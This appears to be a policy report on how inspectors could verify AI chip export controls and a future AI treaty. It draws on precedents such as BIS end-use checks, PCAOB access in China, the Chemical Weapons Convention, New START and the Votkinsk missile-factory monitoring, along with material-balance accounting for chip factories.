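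Chinese officials became much more cooperative. Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at BIS, told a Senate hearing that the agency had completed more than 90 checks in China in seven months, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China*. He credited the new policy. It probably helped, but China also abandoned its strict Covid restrictions in December 2022, which would have made visits easier anyway.

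The policy works by making Chinese companies pressure their government, so it depends on companies that want to keep buying American goods. It is also slow, because a buyer could have 120 days before BIS started to put it on the Entity List, which is enough time to move a few racks of servers.

Officials were less precise in 2026. At the House hearing in February, members asked David Peters, Axelrod's successor, whether China was delaying checks. He had "not yet seen evidence" that it was blocking requests for extended periods, Mangalorean reported, though he agreed that delays of a year would be unreasonable. His answer is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how long each request took. Whether China delays checks matters more now that some advanced chips can go there legally. In January 2026, BIS began to consider licences for these chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse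 them, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

### Easier licensing in return for access

BIS can also gain access for inspectors through its Validated End-User (VEU) programme. It vets a foreign buyer that agrees to let inspectors in, and exporters can then ship approved goods to that buyer without applying for a licence each time. The programme originally served companies in China and India. In October 2024 BIS extended it to data centres in other countries where AI chips needed a licence, except countries under an American arms embargo.

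Under the terms in the Federal Register (2024), an applicant had to describe its security and, unless the law forbade it, list its current and potential customers. BIS and the other agencies deciding on the application would consider whether the applicant agreed to on-site reviews by American officials and whether its government had given assurances about how the chips would be used. A successful applicant had to report to BIS twice a year on its stock of chips, how they were being used and by which customers. It also had to let officials review the underlying records on site. BIS could suspend or revoke its status at any time.

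This arrangement could be attractive to a data centre, because faster deliveries are valuable when chips become outdated quickly and an honest operator has little to fear from a count. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* noted that the scheme was harder to enter than the existing one, and BIS expected only about ten applications. Smugglers would not apply, so the programme was better suited to monitoring large, respectable buyers than to finding bad ones.

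In January 2025 BIS published stricter terms as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The terms required a company with VEU status to account for its chips building by building every six months, including any it had lost, damaged, moved or resold, and to cooperate when BIS audited its records and facilities. A company that broke the terms could lose its status in one country or worldwide, and BIS could also deny it further chips. These terms would have given inspectors a good starting point for a physical count, but BIS never enforced the rule.

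A company's consent to inspection is not enough if its government objects. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2008 that the United States had no specific agreement with China for on-site reviews of VEU companies. The 2024 scheme handled this problem more sensibly by involving the host government before the first shipment. But a general assurance about safe use is weaker than a promise to admit inspectors within, say, two days.

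The US government can also end the bargain whenever it chooses. BIS removed three Chinese facilities from the older programme at the end of 2025, as Miller & Chevalier report. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 then abolished VEU status for data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Under the new rule, BIS relies more on exporters to find out about their buyers. An exporter must be able to show what checks a foreign data centre makes on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, and the sale then needs a licence. Data centres therefore have a strong reason to share their records, but the rule does not require them to let anyone in.

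BIS can still ask for physical access when it grants a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days or risk losing future supplies. BIS could make surprise counts a condition of those licences. It has less leverage when an American-owned company builds a data centre in Malaysia or another of the five countries the rule singled out, because those shipments need no licence if the exporter reports them. In that case, BIS would have to rely on its powers over the parent company's records in the United States.

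Some of these licence conditions may be open to challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access to chips, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. If a court decided that BIS could not regulate remote access, any inspection terms that depended on that authority could also be invalid. A challenge would be difficult, however, because the U.S. Code exempts BIS's export control decisions from the usual statute on judicial review.

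### The threat of losing a market

The best evidence that China will admit American inspectors under pressure comes from accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), set up in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. For more than a decade, China cited sovereignty and state secrets to keep the PCAOB from fully inspecting accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. During that time, well over 100 Chinese companies raised money from American investors.

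In December 2020 Congress passed a law banning a company's shares from trading in the United States if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. In August 2022 China signed an agreement that let the PCAOB alone choose which firms and audits to inspect. PCAOB staff could see complete audit files and question the people who had prepared them. More than 30 inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. In December 2022 the PCAOB declared that it had obtained full access. It later reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, so the inspections were evidently substantive.

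The threat of losing a market can therefore work, even against a government that has refused for years. This threat was credible partly because Congress had written it into law, which made it hard for officials to trade away. China also badly wanted to keep its access to the market. But the threat may have limited what the inspectors could find, because two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

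The same result would be harder to get for AI chips. The accounting inspectors read archived files in Hong Kong, and giving a few weeks' notice did little to reduce the files' value. Servers can be moved out of a building overnight, so a chip inspector needs to arrive quickly and at the right address. Some of the sites may serve military customers. China is also trying to replace American chips with its own, and in 2025 its authorities discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia models.

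The approach is more promising in countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which want to host large data centres and have no domestic substitute for Nvidia's chips. BIS has warned only that it will "consider" import restrictions or tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion. A law that stopped chip sales to any country that had blocked an inspection for, say, 30 days would be closer to what worked in accounting. It would also punish honest buyers in that country, so Congress might prefer to apply it first to the company concerned.

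### Which European laws allow physical inspection

Several European Union laws might bring officials into contact with AI companies, but the law that seems most relevant doesn't always give officials the right to enter a building.

| EU law | Whom it covers | Can officials enter a building? | What they would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers of models such as those behind chatbots | No | Documents and the model itself |
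| AI Act, rules for high-risk AI systems | Companies that supply AI for uses such as hiring or medical devices | Yes, national authorities can | Whether the system meets safety rules |
| Digital Services Act | Online platforms, search engines and hosting services | Yes | Handling of illegal content and other risks to users |
| Dual-use Regulation | Exporters and brokers of goods with civilian and military uses | Yes, where national law provides for it | Whether exports had the necessary licences |

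Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and test the model through a software connection or by examining its source code. It cannot enter a data centre to check how much computing the developer used, even though the Act's stricter duties depend on that figure. These powers also don't cover a cloud provider that rents chips to the developer, unless the provider develops models itself. National authorities can make unannounced visits when they enforce the rules for high-risk systems, but that right comes from an older regulation on product safety checks.

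The Digital Services Act gives much stronger powers of entry. The Commission can inspect the premises of platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its officials can copy records, seal rooms and require staff to explain how the company's algorithms work. A company that refuses can face a fine of up to 1% of its annual worldwide turnover. National police can help the officials get in, with a court's approval where national law requires it. National regulators have similar powers over smaller services, including cloud hosting. But all these officials must be investigating a suspected breach of the Digital Services Act, so they could not use these powers just to count chips.

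The Dual-use Regulation is the most useful of these laws for dealing with smuggling. It requires each member state to give its authorities the means to check exports, which may include a right to enter the premises of anyone with an interest in an export transaction. Dutch officials could therefore visit a Dutch distributor suspected of sending servers to China. However, they would be enforcing European and Dutch export rules, and would need a separate legal basis to act on an American restriction that the EU had not adopted.

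## Access under an international agreement

Governments that sign an arms control treaty agree to admit foreign inspectors before anyone knows which site the inspectors will ask to see. BIS has no such promise from China and has to request each visit separately. The drafters of an AI treaty could borrow from several existing inspection systems.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It has safeguards agreements with nearly all of these states. Most have also accepted an Additional Protocol, based on a 1997 model text written after inspectors missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under New START, signed in 2010, the United States and Russia inspected each other's long-range nuclear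 forces.

A treaty binds governments rather than companies, so each government also needs a law that lets inspectors into private premises. The British energy department (DESNZ) applies the Chemical Weapons Convention to British firms through the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. The equivalent American law, passed in 1998, provides for a warrant if the owner refuses entry. A similar law for AI chips would give American judges clear authority to approve routine inspections, which they now lack.

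### From declaration to report

Each state first declares its sites, telling the IAEA what nuclear material it holds and how its facilities are laid out, or telling the OPCW which plants handle certain chemicals. Failing to declare something is a violation, so inspectors who find an undeclared store do not have to prove what it was for. If an AI treaty worked this way, an undeclared hall of AI chips would be a violation even if the chips were switched off.

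The inspectorate then decides where to go, within limits on inspection time. For a plant that processes plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the IAEA's standard agreement caps routine inspection at 30 × √E inspector-days a year, or 450 if that is higher. E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in a unit that gives more weight to highly enriched uranium. A plant with an E of 400 can receive up to 600 inspector-days, and one with four times that E can receive only twice as many. An AI treaty could use the same formula with E measured in H100-equivalents, so that the largest data centres got the most inspection without taking up all the inspectors' time.

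Advance notice is a harder problem. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another of a violation can demand a challenge inspection, but the host gets at least 12 hours' warning before the team arrives in the country. Counting from that arrival, the host has up to 12 hours to start recording which vehicles leave the site, 36 hours to bring the team to the perimeter and 108 hours to let it in. Inspectors may therefore not get in until five days after the warning, and the exits may go unmonitored for the first 24 hours. Even once monitoring starts, inspectors are not allowed to search people or private cars leaving the site. These limits are tolerable at a chemical plant, where traces can remain in pipes and soil for weeks, but AI chips leave no residue and dozens of them fit in the boot of a car.

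New START had a better rule on notice of inspections. The inspecting side announced its arrival at least 32 hours ahead but named the base only after landing, and the host then had to stop moving missiles in or out of that base. The same rule would suit inspections of data centres.

Inspectors may use only agreed equipment. The IAEA's staff install cameras and seals, measure radiation and wipe surfaces for particles. An OPCW team brings approved instruments but must ask the host to take any photographs it needs, and the host's representatives can sit in on interviews. An AI treaty would have to specify whether inspectors could connect equipment to a server, which a data centre's operator might reasonably fear more than a camera.

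After a challenge inspection, the OPCW team has 30 days to complete its final report. The member states then decide whether there was a violation. They also consider whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, in which case it may have to bear the cost.

| | IAEA safeguards agreement | Additional Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention | New START (expired) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
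| Notice | 24 hours to a week for routine visits; some may be unannounced | 24 hours, or 2 hours if inspectors are already on the site | 48 hours to 5 days at most industrial plants; 12 hours before arrival in the country for a challenge | 32 hours before arrival in the country; base named after landing |
| Quota | Inspector-days per facility | None | Yearly limit for ordinary chemical plants; none for challenges | 18 inspections a year for each side |
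| Undeclared sites | By special inspection, which needs the state's agreement | Yes, to take environmental samples, though the state may offer an alternative | Yes, by challenge | No |
| Can the state reject named inspectors? | Yes, at any time | Yes; silence for three months counts as consent | Yes, but not after notice of an inspection | Yes, from the other side's list |

States can seriously weaken inspections if they have the right to reject inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, and the agency could only protest. The chemical convention limits this tactic by fixing the list of inspectors in advance. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, only specially designated inspectors may carry out challenge inspections, and the OPCW's director-general proposes them from among its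 routine inspectors.

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, are recognised nuclear powers and so accept IAEA inspectors only at sites they have offered. But both admit OPCW inspectors to private chemical plants, which is a closer precedent for inspecting commercial data centres.

### New START has expired

New START allowed each side ten "Type One" inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and eight "Type Two" inspections at other declared sites. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017) explains that inspectors on a Type One visit to a missile base could pick one missile and count its warheads. START I, the treaty's predecessor, had allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* argues that the cut was smaller than it looks, because one Type One visit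 covered what had taken two inspections under START I. But according to the Heritage Foundation's *New START*, which is critical of the treaty, START I also provided for visits to suspect sites, while New START did not.

The two countries had completed 328 inspections when they paused them in March 2020 because of Covid, and the inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia closed its sites to inspectors. TASS's *FACTBOX* reports that Russia's foreign ministry blamed Western sanctions over the war in Ukraine, which it said had left Russian inspectors without flights, transit visas or a way to pay for services. Whether or not this was the real reason, a treaty that settles such practical matters in advance gives countries fewer excuses to refuse inspections.

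President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. He had offered to observe its limits for another year, but not to restart inspections. President Trump rejected the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but in December the association, which campaigns for arms control, still could not identify any negotiations on a replacement.

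### Four designs for AI

None of the main proposals for AI inspections comes from a government. They also answer different questions, which accounts for some of their differences.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list verification methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Those that depend on access are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. At a data centre, inspectors would compare chips with the declared inventory, read activity logs, look for tampering and check that total computing power was below the agreed limit. At a developer, they would review code and interview staff. For each method, the paper also describes ways a state might cheat, such as by falsifying logs or moving the work to an organisation that had never registered as an AI developer. It cites the small number of tightly defined inspections under New START as a precedent,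 although Russia had suspended the treaty the year before.

Scher and Thiergart focus on technical mechanisms rather than the powers of an inspectorate. Most usefully for treaty drafters, they point out that physical access can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet. A state that wants fewer foreigners in its data centres therefore has a reason to pay for better monitoring equipment.

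*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed design, a draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations to prevent AI far more capable than people. Within 120 days, states would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site and register its chips. The American rule of November 2026 starts to restrict renting to Chinese companies at about 50 times that cluster size. States would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

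The draft provides for continuous checks at these sites. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present to approve any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week, so many university laboratories would need American and Chinese approval for fairly ordinary work.

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University drew on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. They found that 95% of the mechanisms in bilateral treaties had states inspecting each other, while 47% of those in multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors. Institutions also used remote monitoring far more than states did. Under their June 2026 proposal, a new organisation would monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud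 activity remotely and send people mainly to investigate anomalies. The figures show which mechanisms negotiators chose but not how well they worked, and treaty drafters often copy from one another.

| Proposal | Routine visits | Permanent presence | Who may trigger a challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Periodic visits to data centres, chip factories and developers | Possible at selected data centres and chip factories | Not specified; short notice on suspicion |
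| Scher and Thiergart | A first count of chips, then checks that they stay in place | Mainly cameras | Outside their focus |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Built into continuous checks at declared sites | Yes, with staff, cameras or sensors | Any member may ask, but the United States and China must both agree |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Only at the most important sites | Remote monitoring instead of staff | An automatic alarm, as well as a state's request |

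Under the draft treaty's challenge procedure, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials from another member could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. But the treaty's executive council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus. This is a serious flaw because either country could veto an inspection of itself. The inspected state would also have to approve the inspectors.

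Scher and colleagues say they modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention a challenge inspection goes ahead by default. Stopping one requires three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member council, or 31 members, to vote against it within 12 hours. Under the draft treaty, the United States or China could block an inspection with its own vote alone.

### Why states don't demand challenge inspections

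No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it came into force in 1997. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that such inspections go unused when the violator has a powerful patron, because a state must be willing to make the accusation. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. They say they have analysed past challenge inspections but haven't yet published the results.

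Syria is the obvious test of whether a powerful ally can block an inspection, since Russia protected it. On 14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites after a suspected chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. Fear of the political consequences of accusing Syria can't have deterred them, because they accused it publicly and then attacked it. Russia couldn't have blocked the request unless 30 other members of the council had voted with it.

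A likelier explanation is that they had little to gain from a challenge inspection. OPCW investigators were already on their way to Syria under another procedure, and security problems kept them out of Douma until a week after the air strikes. A challenge inspection would have faced the same problems. An accuser may also have to reveal its sources, and if inspectors are delayed for five days and then find nothing, their report would help a guilty state. The accuser may also fear a demand to inspect its own sites in return. Cuba has accused the United States of breaking the convention at Guantanamo Bay, and neither country has requested a challenge inspection to test its allegations.

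Experience with nuclear inspections suggests that letting an international agency make the accusation, instead of a state, isn't enough to ensure that inspections happen. The IAEA can request a special inspection on its own initiative, but it has carried out only one, in Romania in 1992, at the government's invitation. North Korea refused its request for another in 1993. When Syria later restricted access to a site where Israel had bombed a suspected reactor, the IAEA did not request one. Its officials also worry about being refused or finding nothing.

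Andersson Sundén and colleagues are probably right that having to make an accusation deters some requests for inspection, especially where the accuser fears retaliation. But an automatic trigger would remove only that obstacle. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, whose global sensor network they take as a model, has no such trigger. Its sensors can detect an explosion, but a state must still request an inspection and 30 of 51 council members must approve it. The treaty has never come into force, so nobody knows how well this arrangement would work.

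A simpler way to avoid accusations is to require no reason for a visit. The United States and Russia completed 328 inspections under New START partly because each had a yearly allowance of inspections, and using it did not imply that the other was guilty of a violation. An AI treaty could give each side, say, 20 such visits a year and let it use a few of them at undeclared sites. Governments would resist this for military bases but would find it easier to accept for commercial buildings.

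### False alarms

An automatic system would have to distinguish illegal training from a new cooling system, a batch of replacement chips or a sudden rush of customers. Suppose it checked 2,000 data centres every month, making 24,000 checks a year. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 240 false alarms a year. If two sites were cheating and the system had a 90% chance of catching each, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. To keep false alarms down to 20 a year, the number of challenge inspections the draft treaty allows in one country, the false-alarm rate would have to be no higher than about 1 in 1,200.

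Nobody has shown that power readings or network traffic can support such accuracy against a government that is trying to deceive. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to tell what chips are doing from power use alone. Cheaters who knew the threshold could stay just under it, or set off alarms with harmless activity until inspectors stopped taking the alarms seriously. A secret data centre might not send any data over the network.

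An alarm that starts an inquiry would be safer than one that sends inspectors immediately. The operator might have 24 hours to explain, while cameras or guards watched the exits. If inspectors couldn't confirm the explanation remotely, they would visit without needing any state's approval. This keeps the main advantage of the Uppsala idea, but gives a cheat a day to prepare.

### When a state refuses

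No treaty has solved the problem of getting inspectors into a site when a state refuses access, even after an alarm has been raised. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may not refuse a challenge inspection, yet the American law that implements the convention allows the president to do so on grounds of national security. When the IAEA asked North Korea for access in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board referred the matter to the UN Security Council, but inspectors did not get in.

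The draft AI treaty has much harsher penalties. Its council could demand more monitoring, require a state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. A member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could also act alone, through cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block any collective penalty against itself. Each would then have few options against the other between unilateral sanctions and an attack. Adding automatic alarms to this system would be dangerous, because a faulty sensor followed by a refusal to admit inspectors might look like evidence of a secret project.

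A more promising clause in the draft requires owners to switch off any chips whose use the inspectorate cannot verify. A state that kept inspectors out of a data centre would therefore lose the use of it until it let them in. Inspectors could measure a large site's power supply from outside to confirm that it had shut down, though a small site would be harder to check. Exporting states could also agree to stop chip deliveries after a refusal, but this would be a weak threat against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

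### Keeping secrets during an inspection

Managed access means the host hides what inspectors don't need to see, while still giving them enough to answer their question. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing it has hidden breaks the convention. New START's inspectors counted warheads under covers, so they learned how many there were but not what they looked like.

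The host may also let inspectors choose some rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If 5 of a site's 100 rooms held undeclared chips and inspectors opened 20, they would have about a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five. A cheating government might risk one such inspection, but probably not one every few months.

To protect chip designs, a factory could show inspectors its wafer counts and order files while covering the screens that display layouts and production settings. To check that a state had not declared a fast chip as a slow one, inspectors could also pick a finished chip and watch the factory test it, with the equipment displaying only whether its speed was above the agreed limit. The test would not detect a hidden function that raised the chip's speed later.

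Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are a more valuable secret because a thief who copies them has the whole model. The draft treaty forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a training site. But it also requires developers to hand over copies of some models on request, and the treaty's technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China. Another provision requires members to get the owner's permission before gaining access to a model they did not train. Unless negotiators resolve this contradiction, an American company's model could reach the Chinese government through the inspectorate.

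Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to rule out large training runs without looking at models. Chips would work in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry a chatbot's answers but not the data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without reading any code. But 128 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would still reach the 10²⁴ operations at which the draft treaty bans training in under eight months, so a strict agreement would need smaller groups or regular checks on each group's activity. Inspectors also wouldn't know what customers asked a permitted model to do, such as design weapons.

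A cloud provider could protect customer data by replacing names with codes and revealing only the records that inspectors picked. Scher and Thiergart also propose rerunning a sample of declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, to confirm that the jobs were what the operator said. They call such a facility "a tall order". Even if states built one, rerunning a job would confirm which calculations the chips had done but not who had ordered them, and inspectors who saw only coded names could not tell whether several customers were fronts for the same company.

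## Inspecting chip factories and packaging plants

An inspector at a chip factory can easily count wafers, but has a harder time finding out how many working chips came out of them. The yield, or share of chips on a wafer that work, changes as engineers fix problems, and factories treat it as a trade secret. A factory that understated its yield could sell the undeclared chips.

### What inspectors could count

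An advanced chip spends about three months in the factory. At the end, the factory tests every die while it is still part of the wafer and records which passed. The wafer usually travels whole to the packaging plant, where machines cut it up, discard the failed dies and join the good ones to stacks of memory.

| What to count | How an inspector could count it | How a plant could cheat |
|---|---|---|
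| Wafers started | Production log, compared with deliveries of blank wafers | Log a wafer as a different product |
| Dies cut | Number of wafers times dies per wafer | Leave some wafers out of the count |
| Dies passing test | Test record for each wafer | Record good dies as failures |
| Memory stacks received | Deliveries, compared with the memory makers' sales | Buy extra stacks through another company |
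| Packages shipped | Serial numbers, checked at the loading dock | Send some out through another exit |
| Scrap destroyed | A count before crushing, and a retest of some dies | Crush broken silicon and keep the good dies |

Logging AI wafers as something else may be the simplest of these tricks, because TSMC made nearly 12,000 products for more than 500 customers in 2024. Inspectors would catch this by looking closely at the wafers, since one with 60 large AI dies looks quite different from one with 600 small phone processors, even to the naked eye. They would need permission to open the sealed boxes in which wafers move around the factory.

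Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors also check what kind of chip a factory is making, in case a treaty sets rules for the hardware itself. For example, Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that report their own location, which would work only if manufacturers built the feature in correctly. Chips that meter their own computing are further off. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for them to become widespread. Until then, factory inspections are mainly useful for counting chips.

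### The material balance

Nuclear inspectors look for missing material with a calculation called a material balance:

**Unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts or output − shipments − scrap − closing stock**

If the records are honest and the measurements exact, the answer is zero.

Suppose a factory finishes 10,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, roughly the number of H100 dies that fit, and reports that 70% of the 600,000 dies work. If inspectors know only that the true yield is between 70% and 73%, they can't tell whether the factory made 420,000 good dies or 438,000. Up to 18,000 good dies could therefore go unreported. An H100 contains one such die, so these could become 18,000 chips, nearly 24 times as many as it takes to reach the rental threshold in the November 2026 rule.

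The gap also grows with the size of the factory. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at plants that handle plutonium in bulk. At a plant processing eight tonnes a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, while the IAEA assumes that 8 kg could be enough for a bomb. Unlike plutonium in a pipe, however, dies can be counted one at a time, and the packaging plant is a good place to count them.

Say the packaging plant starts with 5,000 dies in stock and receives the 10,000 wafers, carrying 600,000 more. It ships 405,000 finished chips. It scraps 191,000 dies, of which 180,000 had failed the factory's test and 11,000 were spoiled during packaging. At the end it has 8,000 dies left:

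**5,000 + 600,000 − 405,000 − 191,000 − 8,000 = 1,000**

The unexplained quantity has fallen from 18,000 to 1,000 without the inspectors needing to know the yield. If the factory had recorded 18,000 good dies as failures, packaging them would increase the number of finished chips, and removing them would leave fewer dies in the scrap than the recorded number of failures. If they stayed in the scrap at the packaging plant, one in ten of the supposed failures would work, and testing a small random sample would reveal this.

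Inspectors can also check memory sales. An H200, which uses the same die as the H100, carries six memory stacks, so 18,000 undeclared chips would need 108,000 stacks. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all such stacks. To hide the chips, a packaging plant would therefore need a memory maker's records to be falsified too, or a front company to buy the stacks.

Whether a die "works" depends partly on the definition. Nvidia sells every H100 with some circuits switched off so that it can use dies with minor faults, and a die that isn't good enough for an H100 may still make a useful slower chip. The safest rule would be to treat every die as usable until an inspector has seen it crushed. Inspectors also have to count unfinished output inside the factory as stock. If production takes three months, that is about a quarter of a year's output at any moment.

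The last 1,000 dies in the example might be breakages or counting errors, but inspectors should still ask for an explanation because that many dies would be enough for a cluster above the November rule's threshold. The calculation also covers only the packaging plants that inspectors know about. If the factory sent some wafers elsewhere, the only sign might be in its own shipping records.

### Twenty years at a missile factory's gates

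The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's factories around the clock under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. American inspectors watched a Soviet plant at Votkinsk that had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20. The plant still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar-looking first stages, so the inspectors had to make sure that no SS-20 left the plant disguised as an SS-25. Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II.

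Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant for up to 13 years, starting in July 1988. Most of the Americans at Votkinsk were contractors. They could patrol the perimeter and watch the exits with cameras and sensors, but they could not go into the production buildings. Vehicles too small to carry a missile stage could leave without a search. The inspectors could look inside larger ones, and up to eight times a year they could have a missile canister opened.

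The worst dispute was over an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which the Americans installed to check the size of missiles inside their canisters. The treaty allowed imaging equipment, but the two sides had not settled all the details of its use. In March 1990 Soviet officials sent three missiles out of the plant after refusing to let the Americans scan them. The governments then agreed on procedures, and scanning began. INF monitoring ended in May 2001, though the Americans stayed at Votkinsk until December 2009 under START I.

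This is encouraging for anyone who wants permanent inspectors at chip factories. A rival government tolerated foreigners outside one of its most sensitive military plants for more than 20 years, and the arrangement continued despite a serious dispute. Permanent staff also learn what normal traffic looks like, which a visiting team can't do in a day. The CargoScan dispute suggests that negotiators should settle how inspectors will use each piece of equipment before anyone installs it.

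Watching the gates of a chip factory would achieve very little. An SS-25 missile was about 20 metres long, whereas one person can lift a standard carrier of 25 wafers. With 60 dies on each wafer and a 70% yield, that carrier holds 1,050 good dies. Thousands of employees and many delivery vehicles pass through a large factory's gates every day, and 30 inspectors could not search them all.

Chip inspectors would therefore have to work inside, at the test machines, storerooms and loading docks. They would see far more of the host's secrets than the Americans saw at Votkinsk, so the host would want much stricter managed access. Their job would also be harder because a chip factory makes permitted chips all day, and they would have to find out whether it made too many. At Votkinsk, a single SS-20 would have proved a violation. The gate model fits best where a treaty has closed a factory altogether.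 Ansari notes that other researchers have proposed monitoring electricity use to confirm such a shutdown, and a few guards could watch for equipment leaving.

An exchange of inspectors would also be politically awkward. Votkinsk and Magna were in the two countries that had signed the treaty, so each government had a reason to treat the other's inspectors well. TSMC's most important factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory, so Taiwan would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors. An international inspectorate might be more acceptable, since the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites even though Taiwan isn't a member.

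### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

In the best-known case of a factory making AI chips for the wrong customer, TSMC made dies that ended up with Huawei. American rules have barred TSMC from making Huawei's advanced designs since 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-machine maker Bitmain, later ordered dies from TSMC. In 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC told the American and Taiwanese authorities and stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

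BIS put Sophgo on its Entity List in January 2025. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) reports that BIS added 16 companies in that action, citing their part in developing advanced chips for Chinese weapons and surveillance. Outside estimates of how many dies reached Huawei range from about two million to nearly three million, which would have taken tens of thousands of wafers.

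The material balance at TSMC would still have come to zero, because the dies went to the company named on the order. Counting dies at TSMC's usual packaging plants would not have helped either, because Huawei had them packaged in China.

Someone asking about the customer would have had a better chance. The die was designed for AI, and the order was very large for a little-known company. TSMC had also made Huawei's original Ascend 910 before the ban, so its engineers could have compared the two layouts. An inspector could have asked Sophgo to show finished products and name the buyers. These checks are easier to see in hindsight, but they didn't need advanced technology, just someone who had access to the order file and nothing to gain from keeping the order.

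### What factories and packagers must now check

In January 2025 BIS changed what factories have to assume about their customers' designs. A factory or packaging plant must now presume that a logic chip, meaning one that processes data rather than stores it, is an AI chip that needs a licence if it uses 16- or 14-nanometre technology or anything finer and has enough transistors. Under the original rule, the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains, a company could overcome this presumption in three ways:

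- An "approved" or "authorised" designer attests that the chip's performance is below the control limits.
- The factory packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, and attests that it has few enough transistors.
- An approved packaging company attests to the number of transistors.

The basic limit for the last two was 30 billion transistors, while an H100 has 80 billion. The rule estimates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of its silicon by the number of transistors the production process fits into each square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, for example, a chip reaches the limit at 300 square millimetres. An inspector could therefore check an attestation by measuring the dies, without seeing the design.

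The transistor limit left an obvious way around the rule, which 이 (2026) describes in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report for South Korea's Electronic Times. A Chinese investor could set up a shell company in Southeast Asia, divide an AI design into chips below the limit, and have a Korean or Taiwanese factory make them. Worldwide, 24 approved packagers could vouch for such chips, and six of them, including Samsung, were Korean.

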